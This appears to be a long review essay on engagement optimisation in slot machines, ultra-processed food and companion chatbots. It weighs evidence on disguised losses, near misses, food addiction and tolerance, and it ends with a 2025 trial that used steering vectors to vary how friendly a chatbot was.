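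Strictly speaking, slot machines pay out on a random-ratio schedule, though people often call it variable-ratio. In a variable-ratio schedule, the experimenter sets the requirements in advance, for example 2, 5, 8, 12 and 23 pecks in a shuffled order. A pigeon that has pecked 22 times without food is certain to get some on the next peck. In a random-ratio schedule with the same average, every peck has a one in ten chance, however long the bird has gone without food. A gambler who feels that a slot machine is "due" is therefore wrong, though the feeling would be right under a variable-ratio schedule.

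Both schedules make it hard to tell a bad run from a permanent change. If every response is rewarded, one or two failures are enough to show that something has changed. If one response in ten is rewarded at random, the wait for the next reward will exceed 20 responses about one time in eight. So animals trained with occasional rewards keep responding for longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time.

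The comparison with pigeons is limited because a peck takes the bird almost no effort and the food leaves it better off, whereas a slot player pays for every response and loses money on average. The reward schedule alone can't explain why anyone accepts those losses, so researchers have looked at features that make the losses less obvious.

### Losses disguised as wins

Some slot machines let people bet on many lines of symbols at once. A player who bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines may win 30 cents on one line and lose on the other 19. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win, because the machine plays its winning music even though the player has lost 70 cents overall.

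Betting on more lines makes the machine pay something much more often. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* cites a simulation in which a game paid out on 15.4% of spins with one line in play and 47.9% with 20. Spreading a dollar across 20 lines doesn't change the expected loss if every line has the same return. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* notes that players tend to bet on as many lines as they can, and that when they do, they get more disguised losses than real wins.

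The best-supported effect of losses disguised as wins is that players overestimate how often they have won. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies, 11 of which covered disguised losses, and five found this overestimation. *“Losses disguised as wins” in electronic gambling machines contribute to win overestimation* (Myles, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found the same in a large online sample. The sound that accompanies a disguised loss also seems to affect how players respond to it. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020), players responded to disguised losses more as they did to ordinary ones when a negative sound replaced the celebration.

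Studies of bodily responses give similar but less consistent results. In a 2010 experiment, beginners' skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on sweating, rose as much after disguised losses as after real wins. A later study reviewed by Barton and colleagues found no such effect. *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward positivity event-related potential* (Myles, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger reward signal in the brain after disguised losses than after plain ones, in an experiment with 32 people.

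Real gamblers are also more likely to keep betting after a disguised loss than after a plain one. *An empirical real-world study of losses disguised as wins* analysed 2,035,339 bets that 8,636 people made on one day. They were most likely to bet again after a real win, less likely after a disguised loss and least likely after a plain loss. The outcome of each spin is random, so the finding doesn't just reflect differences between players. But a disguised loss also returns part of the bet, so people may continue simply because they have more money left.

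Disguised losses may increase liking too. In one experiment in Barton and colleagues' review, players who got them, in a game without near misses, reported more enjoyment than players who didn't. Optimizing for players' ratings might therefore favor this feature as much as optimizing for the number of bets. The ratings would be honest, but based partly on a mistaken belief about how much the player was winning.

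### Near misses

Two cherries and a lemon look almost like three cherries, but they pay nothing and don't help predict the next spin. Skinner suggested in 1953 that such near misses encourage people to keep playing and cost the owner nothing. Makers can also produce near misses more often than chance would, by weighting the reel positions so that symbols next to the jackpot symbol come up especially often. Barton and colleagues cite an examination of manufacturers' design documents that found near misses at well above the chance rate.

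The evidence that near misses prolong play is much weaker than their reputation suggests. In one of the most cited experiments, Kassinove and Schare gave people 50 spins on a simulated machine, with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, and then stopped all wins and near misses. After that, the 30% group played an average of 10.3 times, compared with 5.9 for the 15% group and 6.7 for the 45% group. But the number of plays varied widely within each group, and a few very persistent players could have raised an average. Other researchers ran three experiments to try to reproduce this result and an earlier one. Only one of the three showed an effect of near-miss frequency, and the most effective frequency was 66%.

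Another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues, found that people played longer if near misses continued after the wins stopped. Pisklak and colleagues noticed a flaw in its design. During the first phase, a near miss came just before every win, so a player who saw one had a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, whereas near misses on a real machine don't predict anything.

Pisklak and colleagues compared near misses with "far misses", which show the same number of winning symbols in positions that look less like a win. In the first experiment, eight pigeons pecked for food until the wins stopped and either near or far misses took their place. The birds then pecked another 613 times on average with near misses and 784 with far misses. In a second version with a different display, the averages were 678 with near misses and 573 with far misses. Both differences could have been due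 to chance. There was also no clear difference when 178 students took the same test.

These null results may not apply to casino players who are already losing. The students paid 5 cents a spin and won 40 cents on one spin in five, so they gained an average of 3 cents a spin until the wins stopped. The method may also be too insensitive to detect a real effect, because in a further experiment even a symbol that reliably predicted food did not keep pigeons pecking after the food stopped.

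In Barton and colleagues' review, most studies found that near misses raised skin conductance, and nine linked them to motivation to play or persist. Yet six of the nine studies of emotional reactions found near misses less rewarding than wins or more unpleasant than other outcomes. If near misses make people want another spin even though they didn't enjoy the last one, wanting has separated from liking. However, FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* lists a preregistered replication with scratch cards, in which near misses increased people's urge to gamble but not the number of cards they bought.

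### Fast play and stop buttons

Faster play raises the cost of an hour at the machine and shortens the wait between a loss and the next chance to win. Some machines have a button that stops the reels early, which speeds up play and may give people a sense of control. In a small experiment published in 2005, Robert Ladouceur and Serge Sévigny found that people played about twice as many games when they had a stop button. Many players believed their timing could change the result, although the machine had already determined it.

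The experiment doesn't show whether people played more games because they felt in control or because each game took less time. If speed was the reason, they might not have spent more time at the machine. A useful test would measure time, money spent and number of games separately.

### What the industry measured

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing machine gamblers and designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). She found that the industry paid close attention to "time on device", how long a person stays at a machine. Designers had learned that many regular players preferred steady small wins to a rare jackpot because their money lasted longer. Lower volatility therefore suited both the players and the industry until the players ran out of money.

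The heavy players Schüll met often said they were not playing to win. One, Mollie, told her that she played to keep playing, and to stay in a "machine zone" where nothing else mattered. Others described losing track of time, their bodies and their worries. Some found a big win irritating because it interrupted the rhythm of play. Those who won usually put the money back into the machine, since more credits let them play longer.

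Experimental psychologists have since studied this absorption under the name "dark flow". *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* and *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* both connect it with multiline games. Small, frequent payouts may contribute to it by giving players something to follow on nearly every spin. Schüll's interviews focus on heavy players in one city, so they show what such players sought but not how common this absorption is.

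It isn't clear whether absorption counts as liking. Suppose a woman rates her ordinary evenings 3 out of 10 because she is anxious, and her evenings at the machine 6. A planner that added up her ratings would count the session as a gain. But the machine may be relieving her distress more than giving her pleasure. Earlier gambling may also have caused some of that distress by putting her in debt, much as earlier drug use causes withdrawal.

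A slot machine is at best an indirect optimizer of liking. Its makers have reason to please players as long as this keeps them betting, which would explain the cheerful sounds and frequent small wins. But they have just as much reason to keep a feature that players dislike if it prolongs play equally well. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain (Annual Report 2025)*, 42% of people who had gambled in the past year rated the last time they gambled above the midpoint of a scale from hating it to loving it, 36% chose the midpoint and 22% rated it below. These ratings are modest for a product that people buy for entertainment, though they cover all gambling, including lottery tickets, and so are only a rough guide to slots.

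### Tolerance, chasing and faster machines

"Escalation" can mean three things in gambling. A player may raise the stakes because the old ones no longer excite them, which would be tolerance. A player may bet more to win back losses, which is called chasing. Or makers may produce more intense machines while each player's habits stay the same.

Clinicians check for tolerance by asking gamblers whether they need to bet more to feel the same excitement. There is little physical evidence of tolerance. In 1993 the psychologist Mark Griffiths measured the heart rates of 15 regular and 15 occasional fruit-machine players. Both groups' heart rates rose about equally during play, but the regular players' rates began to fall as soon as they stopped. Griffiths interpreted the faster recovery as a sign of tolerance, although the similar rise during play suggests that regular players still found the game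 exciting.

Later comparisons of problem gamblers with other people conflict. A study in Barton and colleagues' review found that problem gamblers showed weaker skin responses to wins. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* cites an earlier study in which problem gamblers were much more aroused than other people at a casino. Such comparisons can't show whether anyone's response changed, since people with a weak response to wins may have had it before they gambled. A better test would be to follow the same players at a fixed stake for months and ask how much they enjoyed each session.

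Chasing losses makes gamblers raise their stakes even when they enjoy betting as much as before. A gambler might start with a $1 bet on a game that pays even money, and double her bet after every loss. After six losses in a row she is down $63, and her next bet is $64. She has raised her bet only to win her money back, so she can return to $1 after a win. If she had raised it because of tolerance, meaning she needed a bigger bet to feel excited, she should still need the bigger bet after a win.

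Researchers can look for loss chasing in gambling companies' records, but they first have to decide what counts as chasing. Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *Winning and losing in online gambling*, divided chasing within a session into the decision to stop, the size of the next bet and the speed of play, and applied this to more than 10 million rounds of an online game by over 2,500 players. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* criticizes the usual diagnostic description, returning another day to win money back, because people also chase losses without leaving the game. It describes another study that compared each customer's largest deposit with their first. A high ratio shows escalation, but tolerance, chasing or a pay rise could all produce it.

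Speed of play is also ambiguous. According to *Am I Winning or Losing?*, people usually start the next round sooner after a loss than after a win. They may be eager to recover the money, or they may pause to enjoy a win, much as pigeons pause after food.

The clearest escalation is in the machines. Older ones had three reels and a single line to bet on, while newer ones may have 20 lines or more. According to Schüll, replacing the handle with buttons allowed about 600 games an hour instead of 300, and banknote readers removed the pauses to insert coins. She also argues that regular players got used to each new design and sought out faster or more complex ones, which makers then supplied. But makers also compete for space in casinos, which could drive them to increase speed even if no player ever adapted. Wins became smaller and more frequent on many games, so the industry increased the frequency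 of the stimulus more consistently than its strength.

### Most players do not escalate

Most people who gamble never develop a serious problem, which counts against the claim that the schedule alone compels people to bet more and more. The Gambling Survey for Great Britain questioned 20,775 adults in 2025 using the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a set of nine questions about behaviour and harm. It found that 2.4% of adults scored 8 or more, which indicates problem gambling, while 3.5% scored from 3 to 7 and 7.8% scored 1 or 2. The Gambling Commission's *Commission publishes third annual Gambling Survey for Great Britain* (2026) describes the rate of problem gambling as stable since 2023.

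The share is larger among people who gamble often. In the four weeks before the survey, 27% of adults had gambled on something other than lottery draws. If that group included all the problem gamblers, they would make up about 9% of it. The estimates may be off, because people who gamble may be more willing than others to answer a survey about gambling. *OSR Tells Gambling Commission to Flag GSGB Survey Bias* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Britain's statistics regulator told the commission in November 2026 to explain the survey's bias more clearly.

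These scores also don't measure escalation. Someone can lose control while betting the same amount every day, and a rich person can raise their stakes for years with little harm.

A small minority of players can also supply much of the revenue that an optimizer is trying to increase. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* cites an estimate that problem gamblers provided 24.1% of Ontario's revenue from government-run gambling, and a larger share of its revenue from machines. If 3% of customers supplied 24% of revenue, for example, each would be worth about ten times as much as the average customer outside that group. A design change that intensified only their play could look like a success in total revenue, even though most players' behavior had not changed.

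### British limits on speed and stakes

Britain has tried to limit how fast people play online slots and how much they bet per spin. In late 2021 the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, set a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin. It also banned features that speed up play or celebrate payouts no larger than the bet. A speed limit for other online casino games followed in January 2025. The first legal limits on online slot stakes were £5 a spin for all adults from 9 April 2025 and £2 for those aged 18 to 24 from 21 May.

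These rules still allow heavy losses. At one spin every 2.5 seconds, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour. With a 95% return, the average loss would be £360 an hour at £5 stakes and £144 at £2 stakes.

If players adjusted their bets to keep their excitement constant, slower games should have led them to raise their stakes. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) found no such increase after the 2021 limit on game speed, and play became less intense. It also found no sizeable move to other gambling products, while revenue from slots continued to grow. This is some evidence against strong tolerance in the average player, though a minority could have compensated without noticeably changing the averages.

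The stake limits have not reduced the total amount people lose. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares the first three months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, just before the limits took effect.

| Online slots | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' revenue after paying winnings | about £690 million | £773 million |
| Spins | about 23.5 billion | 25.1 billion |
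| Revenue per session | £4.01 | £3.82 |
| Spins per session | 136 | 124 |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Sessions became shorter and cheaper, but some operators changed how they measured sessions during the year, which could explain part of the difference. The totals, which don't depend on how sessions are measured, imply that players lost about 3.1 pence per spin in 2026, up from 2.9 pence. A maximum stake can't raise the average stake by itself, so customers who were below the limit may have bet more, or games may have paid back a smaller share. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that revenue from all online casino games rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026.

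According to the Regulatory Policy Committee (2024), which reviews the government's impact assessments, the limits aimed to make losses less intense for people who were suffering gambling harm or at risk of it. Rising national revenue doesn't show whether the limits failed, because the totals don't separate these people from everyone else or show how much they would have lost without the limits. The 2025 survey doesn't show this either, because interviews began before the limits took effect and its questions about problem gambling cover the previous 12 months. The Gambling Commission has promised early results from a formal evaluation by the end of 2026.

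Stricter rules will apply to new gaming machines in venues such as arcades and betting shops from June 2027, but existing machines are exempt. The rules include time and loss limits, a ban on features that speed up play or stop the reels early, and a display of the player's net position (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). The display should make disguised losses easier to recognize, since the total will fall even when the machine signals a win.

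## Ultra-processed food: engineered palatability and the dispute over food addiction

An oystercatcher, a shorebird, will try to sit on an artificial egg far bigger than its own even when its real eggs lie beside it. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who described this in the mid-twentieth century, used the term supernormal stimulus for an exaggerated model that animals prefer to the real thing. Newly hatched herring gulls peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In another of Tinbergen's experiments, they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The animals seem to respond to a few simple features, such as size or contrast. Oystercatchers don't encounter giant eggs in the wild, so there was no selection pressure to reject them.

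Food may work in a similar way. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and factories can now make foods much sweeter than fruit. Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026), in *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food*, note that plain M&M's are about 55% sugar by weight, while a banana is 22–23% carbohydrate. But too much sugar makes a drink cloying, so manufacturers can't keep improving it by adding more. Gearhardt and colleagues also stress the combination of refined carbohydrate and fat, which they describe as almost nonexistent in nature. Breast milk is at least a partial exception, since it gets about half its calories from fat and 40% from sugar.

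Tinbergen's experiments recorded what animals did, which may reflect wanting more than liking. They also don't suggest that the response fades, or that a bird that prefers a giant egg one spring needs a larger one the next. Supernormal stimuli could therefore explain why some foods attract people strongly from the start, but not why anyone would need more of them over time.

### Ultra-processed and hyperpalatable

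"Ultra-processed" describes how a food is made. The term comes from Nova, a system that sorts foods into unprocessed or minimally processed foods, cooking ingredients such as oil and sugar, processed foods, and ultra-processed foods. Ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations, mostly of cheap ingredients and additives, that contain little whole food. Critics call the system imprecise. When two people independently classified the ingredients for a Dutch feeding trial, they disagreed about 9% of the dinner foods.

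"Hyperpalatable" describes what a food contains. The psychologist Tera Fazzino and her colleagues proposed a definition in 2019 that covers three combinations:

- Fat and salt: more than 25% of calories from fat, and at least 0.3% sodium by weight.
- Fat and sugar: more than 20% of calories from fat and more than 20% from sugar.
- Carbohydrate and salt: more than 40% of calories from carbohydrate, and at least 0.2% sodium by weight.

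Some ultra-processed foods, such as diet cola, are not hyperpalatable, and some hyperpalatable foods, such as well-salted potatoes fried at home, are not ultra-processed. A food can also meet Fazzino's definition of hyperpalatable without anyone liking it much, because the definition is based only on the food's ingredients.

### How makers tune a food

Slot machine makers look mainly at how people play, but food companies also ask people how much they like the product. The journalist Michael Moss reported in 2013 that the consultant Howard Moskowitz had tested 61 formulas for a new flavour of Dr Pepper in 3,904 tastings. Moskowitz used such ratings to find the "bliss point", the level of sweetness that people like best. This method optimizes liking directly, but a few sips can't show how liking changes over a whole can or a year of drinking the product.

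Gearhardt and colleagues describe several other ways to make a food more rewarding, including combining carbohydrate with fat, because the two act on the brain through separate pathways from the gut. They report that in animals the combination raises dopamine far more than fat alone does. The size of the difference is unclear because they give some figures as a percentage of the normal level and others as an increase above it (150% of normal is a 50% increase).

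Removing fibre and water and breaking down a food's structure also makes it softer, so people need to chew less and can digest it sooner. Some makers add enzymes that break down starch much as saliva does. Gearhardt and colleagues compare this speed to that of cigarettes, which deliver nicotine to the brain within seconds, because drugs that act faster tend to be more addictive. But there is also a simpler way soft food can increase intake, which is that people can eat more of it before they feel full.

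Makers can also design a flavour to fade. In a television interview quoted by Gearhardt and colleagues, a flavour designer at Givaudan, one of the largest flavour companies, said that "you're not going to eat more of it if it lingers". Moss described a related method, used in cola and Doritos, of blending many flavours so that none stands out. This may delay sensory-specific satiety, the loss of liking for a food as people eat it. Both methods work within a single sitting. A crisp whose taste vanishes in seconds brings the next bite sooner, but crisps don't have to taste stronger over time. The interview also shows only what the designers intended, not how much more people ate.

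### Eating more without liking it more

The best-known test of whether ultra-processed food makes people overeat is *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019). Twenty adults lived in a US National Institutes of Health research hospital for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered them twice as many calories as they needed and let them eat as much or as little as they liked at every meal. The two diets offered similar amounts of sugar, fat, fibre and protein.

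People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet, and they gained 0.9 kg on the first and lost 0.9 kg on the second. They did not rate the ultra-processed meals as clearly more pleasant. The ratings differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance, although the margin of error allows for a difference of up to about 11 points. People also reported similar hunger, fullness and satisfaction on the two diets.

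Hall and colleagues suggest several explanations for the extra calories people ate on the ultra-processed diet. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed food had about 85% more calories per gram. People also ate it faster, by 17 calories a minute. It contained slightly less protein, and if people keep eating until they have had enough protein, this could explain at most half of the extra calories.

The same institute ran a second trial to separate these explanations. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presented interim results from 18 people who each followed four diets for a week.

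| Diet | Share of calories from ultra-processed food | Share from hyperpalatable food | Calories per gram, without drinks | Extra calories eaten per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 | (comparison diet) |
| Ultra-processed, low in both calorie density and hyperpalatable food | 81% | 55% | 1.01 | about 170 |
| Ultra-processed, high in calorie density only | 80% | 56% | 1.90 | about 800 |
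| Ultra-processed, high in both | 88% | 74% | 1.95 | about 1,000 |

Calorie density made by far the largest difference, about 630 calories a day. More hyperpalatable food accounted for about 200, and ultra-processing without either feature for about 170, though both of these differences could have been due to chance. Again, people did not rate any diet as clearly more pleasant. The final figures may differ, since the registry entry on BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists 66 participants and a completion date of August 2025. The test of hyperpalatability was fairly weak because hyperpalatable food supplied more than half of the calories even on the "low" diets.

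*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch trial of food texture in which 41 adults ate two diets for two weeks each. Both diets were about 95% ultra-processed and had the same calorie density, but one contained foods people eat slowly and the other foods they eat quickly. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and differences in liking did not explain this. However, the researchers measured liking from a single bite at the start of each meal, so they would have missed any difference in how fast liking faded during the meal.

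Other trials show that the size of the effect depends heavily on the foods. Nestle (2024) reports that men in a Japanese trial ate 813 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet, which the researchers attributed to less chewing. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* points out that the trial included only nine men, who knew which diet they were on, and that the diets differed in fibre. In an English trial, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, 55 adults received two diets that followed official dietary advice, for eight weeks each. They lost 1.05% of their body weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2.06% on the minimally processed one. More protein may also reduce overeating. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 adults ate 196 fewer calories a day when equally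 palatable ultra-processed meals contained more protein, though they still overate.

Two 2026 reviews criticize how these trials handled taste. One, *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, lists poor control of palatability among the problems it found in nine trials. Hall's first trial compared very different dishes, such as ravioli and baked cod. Similar average ratings could hide a few dishes that people loved and ate in large amounts.

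Food intake can rise without any increase in liking or wanting, so even if the ratings are roughly right, they don't show that ultra-processed food raises wanting without liking. Suppose two cakes taste equally good, but one is softer and has twice as many calories per gram. Someone who eats until full will take in more calories from the softer cake even if they never crave it. Hall's participants reported no more hunger on the ultra-processed diet, which fits this explanation better than increased wanting. A company would have reason to prefer the softer cake if it optimized its recipes for the amount sold, but not if it optimized them for ratings.

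### Rats that ignored the warning light

The addiction argument relies heavily on an experiment that Paul Johnson and Paul Kenny published in 2010. They gave some rats nearly unlimited access to bacon, sausage, cheesecake, frosting and chocolate for 40 days, others access for an hour a day, and others only ordinary chow. The first group became obese, and as they gained weight their reward thresholds rose: they needed stronger brain stimulation before they would work for it. The thresholds stayed high for at least two weeks after the rich food stopped, and during that time the rats ate little of the chow still available.

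Johnson and Kenny then trained rats to associate a light with a foot shock. When the light came on during a meal of rich food, rats from the other two groups ate less, but the obese rats kept eating. The obese rats also had fewer dopamine D2 receptors in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward. When the researchers used a virus to reduce these receptors in other rats and gave them extended access to the rich food, their reward thresholds rose much sooner. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation between receptors and weight.

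The pattern resembles that of rats with long access to cocaine, and here too the higher thresholds don't show that the rats enjoyed their food any less. Obesity might have caused the change, but *What Is the Evidence for “Food Addiction?”* (Gordon, Ariel-Donges and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that makes this less likely. In that study, rats on a high-fat diet showed changes in the reward system, and behaviour suggesting a loss of pleasure, before they became obese.

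### The Yale Food Addiction Scale

In 2009, psychologists at Yale, including Ashley Gearhardt and Kelly Brownell, published the Yale Food Addiction Scale, which adapts the diagnostic criteria for drug problems to food. Symptoms include eating more than planned, trying and failing to cut down, and continuing to eat certain foods despite harm. A person is classified as having food addiction if they have several symptoms as well as distress or difficulty in daily life.

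Gordon and colleagues report that about 25% of overweight or obese people meet the scale's threshold for food addiction, compared with 11% of people of healthy weight and 57% of people with binge eating disorder. Food addiction, as the scale defines it, is therefore not the same as obesity or binge eating. But the scale can't prove that food acts like a drug, since someone on a strict diet may repeatedly fail to cut down on chocolate because the diet is unrealistic.

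Brain scans suggest that high food addiction scores may have more to do with wanting than liking. In a study that Gordon and colleagues describe, people with higher scores showed more activity in several reward-related regions while expecting a milkshake. In another, a drug that blocks opioid receptors reduced obese people's motivation for high-calorie food but not their liking of it. Those participants were moderate binge eaters not selected for food addiction.

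Gordon and colleagues reviewed 35 articles and found that 31 supported at least some features of addiction. However, they included only articles that set out to test whether food addiction was a valid idea, which may have left out evidence from studies of other questions. They also counted a feature as supported if one study found it.

### Food and cigarettes

In February 2026, Gearhardt, Brownell and the historian Allan Brandt argued that many ultra-processed foods have more in common with cigarettes than with fruit and vegetables. People used tobacco and maize for centuries before industry concentrated the rewarding ingredients in both and sped up their delivery. Most cigarettes contain 1–2% nicotine by weight, since less would not satisfy smokers and more would make them feel sick. Food makers similarly avoid recipes that are bland or sickly. The tobacco companies Philip Morris and R.J.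 Reynolds also owned Kraft, General Foods and Nabisco between them from the 1980s until the mid-2000s.

These parallels show that both industries optimize for repeated use, but not that both products are addictive. A bakery that adjusts its bread until customers come back every day is also optimizing for repeated use. Gearhardt and colleagues describe their article as a conceptual analysis rather than a systematic review, and much of their dopamine evidence comes from animal studies.

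McCarthy, Lov and Ferguson (2026) replied in the same journal, the *Milbank Quarterly*, with *Food Industry Engineering Is Less Important Than Access to Gut Microbiota-Accessible Foods*. They argued that Americans' lack of access to varied plant foods, which feed gut microbes, contributes more to obesity than food industry engineering does. They also pointed out that people in feeding trials who switched from ultra-processed to minimally processed food did not report withdrawal symptoms or show signs of tolerance.

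In August 2026, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt replied in *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy* that addiction requires neither withdrawal nor tolerance. They wrote that experts had for decades classed cocaine and nicotine as merely "habituating", because cocaine caused no classic physical withdrawal and tolerance to nicotine levelled off. They added that Hall's trial was not designed to look for withdrawal or tolerance in people prone to addictive eating. Most people who drink alcohol would also feel no withdrawal if they stopped for two weeks, but that doesn't mean alcohol isn't addictive.

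In their answer, they defend the word "addiction" but leave tolerance unresolved. They say there is evidence of tolerance-related processes in animals and people, citing an earlier review that Gearhardt co-wrote. If food can be addictive without tolerance, showing that it is addictive would not show that people need increasing amounts to enjoy it as much as before.

### A milkshake in the scanner

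If ultra-processed food acts on the brain like a drug, it might cause a similar surge of dopamine. *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (Darcey et al., 2025) tested this in 50 adults, using a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes with the tracer for these receptors, so a surge should reduce the tracer's signal. The researchers scanned each person after an overnight fast, and again starting 30 minutes after a milkshake high in fat and sugar. On average, the signal did not change significantly, and people's responses were not clearly related to their weight.

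The responses varied widely. People whose signal fell, as the researchers had predicted, rated the milkshake 73 out of 100 for pleasantness, compared with 48 among those whose signal rose. The first group also wanted more of it. But the researchers formed these groups after seeing the scans, so the finding needs a separate test.

Avena, Gold and Gearhardt (2025), in *Missed signals*, objected that this kind of scan may miss the addictive potential of ultra-processed food. Darcey and colleagues' comparison with drugs partly supports this objection. Stimulants reduce the signal by about 10–20%, but nicotine reduces it by only about 5%, and some nicotine studies have found no clear effect. The milkshake scan also began too late to record dopamine released at the first taste, and the study excluded people with a history of addiction or disordered eating.

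The scan still counts against the popular claim that a milkshake affects the brain like cocaine. It can't rule out a smaller response, and nicotine suggests that a drug can be very addictive without causing a large one. But if the size of the response is a poor guide to addictiveness, the large responses that sugar and fat cause in animals are also weaker evidence for food addiction.

### A substance or a way of eating?

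Another kind of animal experiment tests for cross-sensitization, in which repeated exposure to one substance strengthens the response to another. In 2003, Nicole Avena and Bartley Hoebel found that rats that had binged on sugar daily became unusually active after a small dose of amphetamine. Other animal studies have found no cross-sensitization between palatable food and drugs, so sweet or fatty food does not reliably cause it, and it is not evidence of tolerance even when it occurs.

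The feeding schedule may matter as much as the sugar. Avena and Hoebel's rats went without food for 12 hours a day, which encouraged them to binge when it returned. In 2014 Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues proposed the term "eating addiction" because they saw little evidence that any ingredient acts like a drug, and thought the problem lay in the behaviour. Gordon and colleagues concluded instead that the symptoms fit a substance use disorder better than a behavioural addiction. However, 49 of the 52 studies in their review focused on the addictive potential of certain foods, so they had much less evidence about patterns of eating.

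The two views suggest different remedies. If the food is the problem, manufacturers should change their recipes. If the problem is a cycle of restriction and bingeing, telling people to avoid their favourite foods could make it worse. Both views could be true. People rarely binge on plain foods such as boiled potatoes, so the food may matter even if restriction contributes to bingeing.

### Do people come to need stronger food?

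The feeding trials show no sign of escalation. On Hall's ultra-processed diet, intake started high and fell by about 25 calories each day, or roughly 330 calories over the two weeks. In the final week people still ate 459 more calories a day than on the unprocessed diet. In the Dutch trial, the gap between the fast and slow diets stayed about the same for 14 days. Two weeks is too short to rule out tolerance that develops slowly, but these results suggest that people overeat such food from the first day because of how it is made.

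The Yale scale includes questions about tolerance, such as whether people need to eat more to get the feeling they want. The answers depend on people's memory of how much they used to enjoy food, and people may eat larger portions because they have a bigger appetite, a larger body or a habit of finishing the packet.

Salt provides the clearest evidence that people can come to prefer stronger food. In experiments in the 1980s, Mary Bertino, Gary Beauchamp and Karl Engelman found that people who ate less salt for several months came to prefer less salty food, while people who added extra salt to their meals came to prefer saltier food. Extra salt in tablets did not have this effect, so the change seems to depend on taste. It could lead to escalation if each increase in salt raised the preferred level again, but the experiments didn't show that this happens, or that people on a saltier diet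 enjoyed food at their new preferred level any less. The preference also moved back down when people ate less salt.

In a trial reported in 2025, researchers in the Netherlands and Britain gave 180 adults diets low, medium or high in sweet foods for six months. The diets made no clear difference to how much participants liked sweet tastes. This counts against the idea that eating sweet things makes people need sweeter ones, at least in adults whose tastes are already formed.

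Wanting may change in some people even if liking doesn't. In 2009 Jennifer Temple and colleagues gave women a snack food every day for two weeks. Afterwards, the obese women were willing to work harder for it than before, while the other women were less willing. This looks more like sensitization in one group and boredom in the other than a general need for larger doses.

Nobody has shown that people generally need more or stronger food to get the same pleasure. A direct test would have people rate their pleasure from the same portion repeatedly over months, with enough days between portions for ordinary boredom to fade, and would also let them choose stronger versions of the recipe.

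Escalation is clearer in the food supply than in individual eaters. By Fazzino's definition, the share of hyperpalatable foods in US food databases rose from 49% in 1988 to 69% in 2018. As with slot machines, competition between manufacturers could produce this rise even if people enjoy the older products as much as ever.

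## Four weeks with a companion chatbot: appeal falls while attachment grows

Chatbot developers ask users to rate single replies and train the model to write more like the ones that scored well, much as food companies ask tasters to score a recipe after a few sips. But people may talk to the same chatbot for months, and a rating of one reply can't show how they will feel about the chatbot by then. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people who talked with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They asked separately how much people liked it and how attached to it they had become.

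The trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. There were 20 sessions, each a conversation of five to ten minutes, and 1,820 people stayed until the last one. The trial randomly varied how friendly each person's chatbot was, whether they discussed their own lives or government policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

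### A dial for friendliness

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and alter. The model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before it produces a reply. The researchers added another list, called a steering vector, to the numbers at one of the middle layers.

To find the vector, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one distant, formal reply and one friendly one. The friendly reply might include a joke, a claim to have feelings, a personal disclosure or an expression of interest in the user. A training program adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and the distant ones less likely, while subtracting it did the opposite. The researchers multiplied the vector by a number, λ, to control the direction and strength of its effect. The trial used λ values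 of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unaltered.

The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily friendlier as λ rose and still made sense.

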